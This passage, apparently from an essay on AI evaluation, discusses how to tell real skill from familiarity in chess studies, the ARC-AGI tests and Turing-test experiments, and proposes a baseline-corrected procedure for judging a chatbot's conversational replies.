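In all these studies, the researchers could only estimate how often a task occurred in the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) set the frequency directly by mixing artificial tasks, including a kind of addition and a comparison, into the training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. On examples that weren't in the training text, only the larger models could do tasks that had been rare in training. Rarity itself therefore makes a task harder to learn, though less so for larger models. The leading models are much larger than 4 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how rare a task must be before they fail to learn it.

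### Changing the rules or the wording

An evaluator can also change a familiar rule. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, so item 1 of "red, green, blue" is green. In a 2023 study that McCoy and colleagues describe, Wu and colleagues asked models to predict what programs would do if Python counted from one, which would make item 1 red. The models did reliably worse when the rules were changed, on this and other tasks.

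Rewording a problem without changing its meaning tests whether a system depends on the original wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded the sentences in WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model uses common sense to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Every model tested did worse on the reworded sentences, although the sentences contained the same information. The models were mostly older open ones, such as Llama 2.

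The closest test of newer models keeps the rules and the wording the same. In chess, the same rules apply to positions that occur in thousands of recorded games and to positions that have never occurred. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds. The first kind had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The researchers produced the second by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

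The table shows how often two of the models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

In 14.4% of its answers, Claude made only a notation error, which counted as an illegal move. Even so, both models broke the rules far more often in unfamiliar positions.

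Pleiss and colleagues also let GPT-5 reason at moderate length. They used a chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move from about 51 to 12 in well-known positions. In random positions, it cut the loss from about 850 to 299, which is roughly the value of a knight.

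They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because it removed 77% of the loss in well-known positions but only 65% in random ones. In absolute terms, however, reasoning helped far more in random positions, saving about 550 points per move compared with 40 in well-known ones. The results support the claim that GPT-5 still depended on familiar positions more strongly than they support the claim that reasoning is a form of recall.

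### When the unusual version is harder for people too

Besides being less familiar, random chess positions have different numbers of pieces than well-known ones and often more threats, so a bad move may do more damage. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves than on bad ones, because the rules are the same in every position. Checking whether a move is legal may still take more care in an unfamiliar position.

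A human comparison would help, but neither the chess study nor the cipher studies had people do the same tasks. People also depend on familiarity. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that a chess master remembered positions from real games much better than weaker players did, but had no such advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Reverse alphabetical order is probably harder for most people too, because they learned to recite the alphabet forwards.

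McCoy and colleagues expect unlikely answers and unusual shifts to affect people less than they affect GPT-4, but they also expect people to make some of the same mistakes. They cite an experiment in which readers often took "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. People might well correct "owl" to "own" in the same way.

If people attempt both versions, an evaluator can subtract their drop from the system's:

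$$D_{\text{extra}} = D_{\text{system}} - D_{\text{people}}$$

Suppose a system's score falls from 90% to 60% and people's scores fall from 95% to 80%. The system drops 30 points and people drop 15, so the system's extra drop is 15 points.

The size of the extra drop depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. In points, the system seems twice as dependent on familiarity as people are, but in odds the two are fairly close. The system's odds of success fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of 6, while the people's fall from 19 to 4, a factor of 4.75. The comparison is most reliable if the system and the people do equally well on the usual version.

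Subtracting the drop in human scores from the system's drop can overcorrect, as adjusting for complexity can, because people may do worse on the unusual version partly from lack of practice. The system's extra drop shows whether it depends on familiarity more than people do, but not how much it depends on familiarity in total.

### Skill and the experience behind it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless one also knows what it took to acquire. A developer can produce almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His formal definition gives a system less credit for a skill the more prior knowledge and experience it needed.

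Suppose one person learns to play a new card game well in three rounds and another needs 3,000. Once they play equally well, either would make a good partner, but the first is more likely to do well next week, when the group switches to a different game. Evidence of skill is therefore enough to support a claim that a system is good at one known task, but a claim about unfamiliar tasks requires evidence of how the system learns.

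Nobody can say exactly how much relevant experience a language model has had, so Chollet tried to make a test for which experience would be useless. ARC-AGI-1, published with the 2019 paper, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one grid into another. The test-taker works out the rule from a few example pairs and applies it to a new grid.

Even this test could be partly solved without much intelligence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one worked. Chollet co-founded the Foundation, which now runs the tests.

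The Foundation also believes that later models have learned this type of puzzle in general. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. The rule in a test puzzle may still be new, but the model has trained on many similar ones. As evidence, the Foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as a table of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers.

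### ARC-AGI-3

The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a square. The player has to work out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy introduction.

The designers took several precautions against the problems described in earlier sections:

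- To rule out success by luck, they had a program press random keys for up to a million steps and checked that it never got past any level after the first.
- To make sure that the games differed, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. If two games each needed 100 lines of code, for example, a joint solution of 100 lines would mean that they were too similar.
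- To check the difficulty, they tested the games on people, who could solve all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so trying everything lowers it. How long the system thinks between actions doesn't affect the score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level using the official setup.

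Since then, ARC Prize has reported results for two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, using an adapter for a particular company's models. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, and *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the December results (Faisal, 2026).

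| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, eight months after the launch. Reports that month put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, slightly below the December figure.

The adapter helps a model remember its own reasoning but gives it no information about the games, so the 30 points GPT-6.2 Astra loses without it measure the effect of memory, not familiarity. A claim based on the 100% score should name the setup, because a company that uses the same model without the adapter may get worse results.

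The software around a model can also make up for the model's weaknesses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games.

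Stored answers are a poor explanation for these results. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Winning quickly after working out the rules shows that a system can learn a new game.

It is less clear how far this ability extends. Developers could generate thousands of similar games for training, just as they could grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because its designers meant the private games to differ from the public ones, but all of them are still small puzzles with clear rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considers the robustness of its world models the key unknown. He expects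 it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Problems nobody had solved

An AI system can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge produced it by working with Claude.

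No training text contained either proof, so stored answers cannot explain these results. A system also cannot guess a long proof or pass off fluent mathematical prose as one. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The chance of success without mathematical skill is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio in favor of skill is very large.

The proofs build on published mathematics, as human proofs do. A system may have learned many of the techniques from its training text and combined them in a new way. But finding a combination that works, after experts had failed for decades, is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the construction in its proof is completely new.

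One solved problem shows that a system can succeed, but estimating its success rate requires knowing how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. If a person worked with the system, the result is evidence of what they can do together, and it may be hard to tell how much each contributed.

An AI system that can solve open problems may still do poorly on other unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when OpenAI was puzzled by its low scores on ARC-AGI-3. With the official setup, the model could get stuck on the second level of a simple game.

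The proofs are even weaker evidence of skill in other systems, such as the smaller and cheaper models that many companies use for customer service. They do make it more plausible that the models that produced them are using skill when they do good work in a related field. But they don't make a routine test better at detecting that skill. If unskilled systems pass a bank's test on loan applications nearly as often as skilled ones, a pass is still weak evidence of skill. To learn more, the bank would have to test the model on applications for which the usual decision is wrong.

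## Conversation as a predictable domain

A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, but casual conversation has no fixed set of correct replies. If someone says "I'm exhausted", a friend could reasonably ask why, offer coffee, make a joke or say "me too". An evaluator therefore can't measure competence just by counting correct replies.

Listeners also make up for weak replies. People normally assume a reply is relevant and look for a meaning that makes it so. If the friend says "It's nearly Friday", the tired person will probably take it as encouragement, although the words don't mention tiredness. The same habit can make a reply seem thoughtful even when a program picked it at random.

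### Routines and paired turns

Everyday talk is full of conversational routines, formulaic sequences tied to a situation, such as "nice to meet you". Whole turns are conventional too. In 1973 the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described adjacency pairs, in which one person's turn calls for a particular kind of turn from the other. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and a complaint for an apology, an excuse or a denial. If the second turn doesn't come, the first speaker notices and may repeat the question or take offence.

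In 2000 Andreas Stolcke and colleagues measured how predictable conversational moves are in recorded telephone calls. They sorted the utterances into 42 kinds. Statements made up 36% of them, and signals of listening such as "uh-huh" another 19%. Someone who knew only how common each kind was would face a perplexity of about 11, meaning they would be as uncertain about the next move as if choosing among about 11 equally likely options. Knowing the previous two moves and who was speaking reduced the perplexity to about 5.

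The kind of move is therefore fairly easy to guess, but its content may not be. For example, most people could predict that a shop will apologise for a broken parcel, but not whether it will send a replacement.

### Programs with a well-chosen conversation

Early chatbots succeeded in large part because their makers chose conversations in which weak replies are normal. The best-known example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) explains that ELIZA looked for keywords in the user's sentence, chose the one with the highest rank and reworded the sentence, for example by changing "you" to "I". When a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA repeated the statement back to her. When she mentioned her mother, it asked to hear more about her family.

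Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for ELIZA because a psychiatrist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. A travel agent who said the same thing would seem incompetent. ELIZA had only about 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

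Kenneth Colby's program PARRY, from the early 1970s, imitated a patient with paranoia, whose replies might well be abrupt or suspicious. In a 1979 experiment, psychiatrists trying to tell PARRY from a real patient were right five times and wrong five times. Ten judgements are too few to establish much, and even a perfect imitation of this patient would be little evidence that a program could handle other conversations.

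In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner started an annual contest for programs that imitate people. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges could question each contestant on only one topic, which the contestant chose. Joseph Weintraub's program won the first contest with the topic "whimsical conversation", and half of the ten judges took the program for a person.

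The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the contest in 1994. Restricting conversation to one topic was supposed to make the task manageable, but "whimsical conversation" is a style rather than a topic, and in that style a reply that doesn't follow from the last remark seems playful. Shieber argued that such a contest rewards tricks, and that a full Turing test was too far beyond the programs of the time to be a useful goal. Loebner replied that a regular contest would encourage progress and show how far programs had come. The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995.

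Developers could still choose a convenient character for their chatbot. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its limited English and knowledge.

### What "chat about anything" produces

By 2020, companies were describing their chatbots as "open-domain", meaning they could talk about anything. Testers usually received no instructions except to chat. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2021) examined what people talked about in such tests.

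Doğruöz and Skantze classified conversations by speech event, a recognised kind of conversation with shared expectations, such as gossip or asking a favour. Their list of 39 speech events came from a 1996 study by Goldsmith and Baxter, in which 48 university students kept diaries of their conversations for a week. Doğruöz and Skantze divided the events into informal talk, involving talk (such as conflict and breaking bad news) and goal-directed talk (such as making plans). The list reflects student life, and they don't claim that it is complete.

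Two annotators independently labelled 50 conversations between people and Meena, a Google chatbot. Both labelled 44 as mainly small talk, which Goldsmith and Baxter define as talk to pass time and avoid being rude. Both labelled one as "joking around". They disagreed about three and left two unclassified because the tester seemed to be running a Turing test.

The annotators also labelled 50 conversations between pairs of people who had been given much the same instructions, and 49 of these were small talk. The testers' low expectations of a chatbot therefore can't be the main reason for the lack of variety, since strangers with no reason to talk also make small talk when both are human.

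Doğruöz and Skantze then ran a pilot test of 16 speech events with Blender, a Facebook chatbot from 2020. One tester held two conversations of each kind, one with Blender and one with a person who didn't know in advance what kind it would be. Five judges, who believed that both transcripts came from chatbots, compared each pair on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the human). The table shows their average ratings for six of the speech events.

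| Speech event | More coherent | Sounds more human | Preferred for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision-making | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The judges never preferred Blender on average. In the decision-making conversation, the tester suggested that they decide together how to spend $1,000. Blender said it would buy a video game, recommended getting a cashier's check, and then asked whether the tester had any pets. Each reply would have been acceptable in small talk, where people change the subject freely, but together they made a joint decision impossible.

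In an earlier evaluation by Blender's developers, judges preferred Blender to a human partner in 49% of comparisons. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that it did so well because the test was almost entirely small talk. Their ratings don't clearly support this, because the human's lead in coherence was 2.2 for small talk and about 2.2 on average across all 16 speech events. Something else must explain at least part of the difference between the two evaluations. Their pilot had only one pair of conversations for each event and only one tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot and had instructions to keep pursuing the speech event. The finding about what "chat about anything" produces is much better supported than the one about what Blender could do.

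In a 2022 essay, *How open are the "open-domain" chatbots and do we really need them?*, Doğruöz and Skantze said that they hadn't tested newer chatbots such as Google's LaMDA, but that the usual evaluations couldn't show whether these were any more versatile. They developed the explanation in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023). People rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, including why they are talking. Human conversations vary because their situations vary, so removing the situation to make a test more open makes the conversations narrower. Changing the topic isn't enough to restore the variety, because the same topic can come up in different kinds of conversation, as when people recap a trip to Paris, ask for advice about one or plan one together.

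Current models would be unlikely to make Blender's mistakes. But however good a model is, a test that elicits only small talk is still no evidence that it can handle other kinds of conversation.

### Language models in the Turing test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first study in which AI systems passed a standard three-party Turing test. The final version is Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid recruits from the website Prolific. They played 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

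Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA took part as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each system for the person.

| System | Win rate |
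|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A system that interrogators can't tell from a person should win about half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people.

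Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about things like the other person's day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. They most often justified their verdicts by the style of the language and the flow of the conversation.

### How much small talk could explain

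ELIZA is a rough baseline for stock replies, since it uses a fixed set of patterns and doesn't model what the conversation is about. It won 23% of its games, nearly half the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although both are far more capable at almost everything else. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona, so a large part of the result depends on sounding like the right sort of person.

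Jones and Bergen accept that style matters but argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because to win half its games, a system has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is a good reply to the suggestion that interrogators are gullible, since they correctly rejected ELIZA in most games. It is less convincing if the real person has no chance to stand out in the conversation. When an interrogator asks how someone's day is going, a student might answer "pretty tired, had class all morning", and a language model can write that just as easily.

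The published figures put a rough limit on how many wins small talk can explain. Suppose small talk was as common in the games of GPT-4.5 with the persona as in the whole study. Out of every 100 games, 61 would include small talk and 39 would not. Even if the model won all 61, it would still need to win 12 of the other 39 to reach its 73% win rate. That is 31% of the games without small talk, not far above ELIZA's win rate of 23%. On these figures, small talk can't explain every win, but it could explain most of them. The transcripts are public, so researchers can make a better estimate by comparing games with and without small talk.

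ELIZA's score may also understate what stock replies could achieve. A therapist's questions sound odd in a chat between students, and a program with a few hundred casual replies in the voice of the persona might have done better. But some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were judging by what they expected of chatbots, so their choices don't show that ELIZA's replies were any good.

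The most accurate interrogators said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Few interrogators used the strange messages, so it is unclear whether the messages worked or the people who thought of them were better at the game. But we would expect this pattern if the models were most convincing in familiar kinds of conversation.

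### Longer tests and critics

Five minutes may be too short to get beyond small talk. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and games of exactly 15 minutes, which had a median of 22 messages each. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The win rates of ELIZA and Llama were both about 10 points lower than in the five-minute games with Prolific participants, but Llama still did as well as a real person.

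Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a test without a time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, they also ran the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators identified the man in only 43% of those games. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages interrogators from probing further.

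The time limit probably isn't the main reason for the difference. In Temtsin and colleagues' data, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Their games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as the games that GPT-5 and Llama passed. They used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and prompted it to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors. They also prompted it to make chit-chat, so a system can fail even when it only makes small talk.

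Other tests have varied the format and language. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those with a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 participants completed it.

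*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) responds to the complaint that the test encourages machines to fool people, tracing it to Weizenbaum's interpretation of the test rather than to Turing. Turing's version let the interrogator ask about almost anything. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study had the same freedom but mostly made small talk. Their verdicts are good evidence that the models could pass as strangers in a short chat, which matters a great deal for fraud, but weaker evidence about the kinds of conversation that hardly came up.

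### Inventing a shared shorthand

Some conversational skills can't come from a stock of phrases, because the speakers have to invent the phrases as they talk. Two people assembling furniture together may first say "the long piece with three holes at one end" and soon just say "the flute". Nobody else would know which piece they meant, and no training text could supply that meaning in advance.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. Both partners saw a grid of ten figures. One described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, so every figure came up five times. Each description can be scored by whether the partner picks the right figure, and a stock description that fits every figure would succeed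 only one time in ten.

The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy by the end | Words per description at first | Words by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

People compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, and soon shortened the comparison to a name. GPT-5 mostly described the arrangement of the shapes. When two copies of GPT-5 worked together, they settled on consistent descriptions and became almost perfect at the task, but their descriptions stayed long. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

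In a second experiment, some people played with a GPT-5 instructed to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over time. Messages in these games were about as short as those in games between two people, but accuracy and the reuse of words were still lower. 59% of its partners thought it was human, which isn't significantly different from guessing, compared with 84% of people whose partner was human. A system can therefore seem human to many people while communicating with them less well than a person would.

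GPT-5 formed conventions with a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to start with similar ways of interpreting the figures, so success depends on the pair and not on either partner alone. Anyone claiming that a system can develop a shared shorthand should therefore specify the partner. The experiments used GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better.

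### A procedure for testing conversation

Few conversations have a built-in answer key, so a correction for the rest has to rely on people's judgements. The procedure proposed below takes its parts from existing research, but the combination is untested.

1. List the speech events that the claim covers and collect real human conversations of each kind. A claim about a companion app might need small talk, complaining, talking about problems and breaking bad news. Give testers a situation and a reason to talk, since an invitation to chat produces mostly small talk.
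2. Measure how predictable each speech event is. Stop each conversation before a randomly chosen turn and ask several people to write what they expect next. Other people then judge how often the guess makes the same kind of move as the real turn, and how often it also says much the same thing.
3. Give the system the same conversation up to the same point and record its reply.
4. Prepare two baseline replies. A stock reply comes from a short fixed list for that speech event, such as "Oh no, I'm so sorry". A moved reply is something that a person really said at a similar point in a different conversation of the same kind.
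5. Show judges the conversation with the real human reply and one of the other replies, without saying which is which. Ask which reply fits better.
6. Report the results separately for each speech event.

The third and fifth steps develop Doğruöz and Skantze's suggestion that judges compare a chatbot's reply with what the person in the original conversation said. The moved reply is a blind baseline because a person wrote it fluently but knew nothing about the conversation in which it now appears. If judges like it nearly as much as the real reply, they are probably supplying the connection between reply and conversation themselves.

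Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) used a similar comparison in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* to test whether two GPT-4o agents pick up each other's sentence structures. Some structures are so common that both agents would use them anyway, which could be mistaken for adaptation. The researchers therefore compared how often a structure from the second half of a conversation had appeared in the partner's first half with how often it had appeared in the first half of an unrelated conversation. The odds were about 22% higher within the same conversation for the GPT-4o agents, and about 26% higher for people talking by telephone.

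Judges who can't tell the system's replies from human ones will prefer each about half the time, so the corrected score has a benchmark of 50% instead of 100%:

$$C = \frac{S - B}{0.5 - B}$$

$S$ is the rate at which judges prefer the system's reply to the human one, and $B$ is the same rate for the better of the two baselines. The table shows invented results for two speech events.

| Reply that judges prefer to the human one | Small talk | Breaking bad news |
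|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | 35% | 25% |
| Moved reply | 40% | 10% |
| System's reply | 48% | 40% |
| Corrected score | 80% | 60% |

The system seems better at small talk, but its small-talk score is much less certain. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on the system's percentage is about 7 points, which alone gives the score a range of 10% to 150% for small talk and 32% to 88% for bad news. A moved reply works so well in small talk that the test can barely distinguish a good system from a blind one. Evaluators who want evidence of conversational skill should therefore use most of their comparisons on speech events in which the baselines do badly.

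Blender's main weakness was keeping a conversation on course, which can't be judged from single replies. The evaluator should also run whole conversations and check their results where possible. For example, after two speakers make plans, each can separately write down the time and place, and their answers should match.

Judges may also prefer the system's replies because they are longer or better written, which could push its score above 50% without showing that it understood more. Asking judges which reply fits the conversation, and correcting spelling in all the replies, reduces this problem but won't remove it.

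Choosing the right formula can take skill, so a system shouldn't lose credit for using a conventional phrase such as "I'm sorry for your loss" at a funeral. The evaluator can test for this skill by including conversations in which the usual reply would be a mistake, such as one in which the speaker is relieved that a long illness is over.
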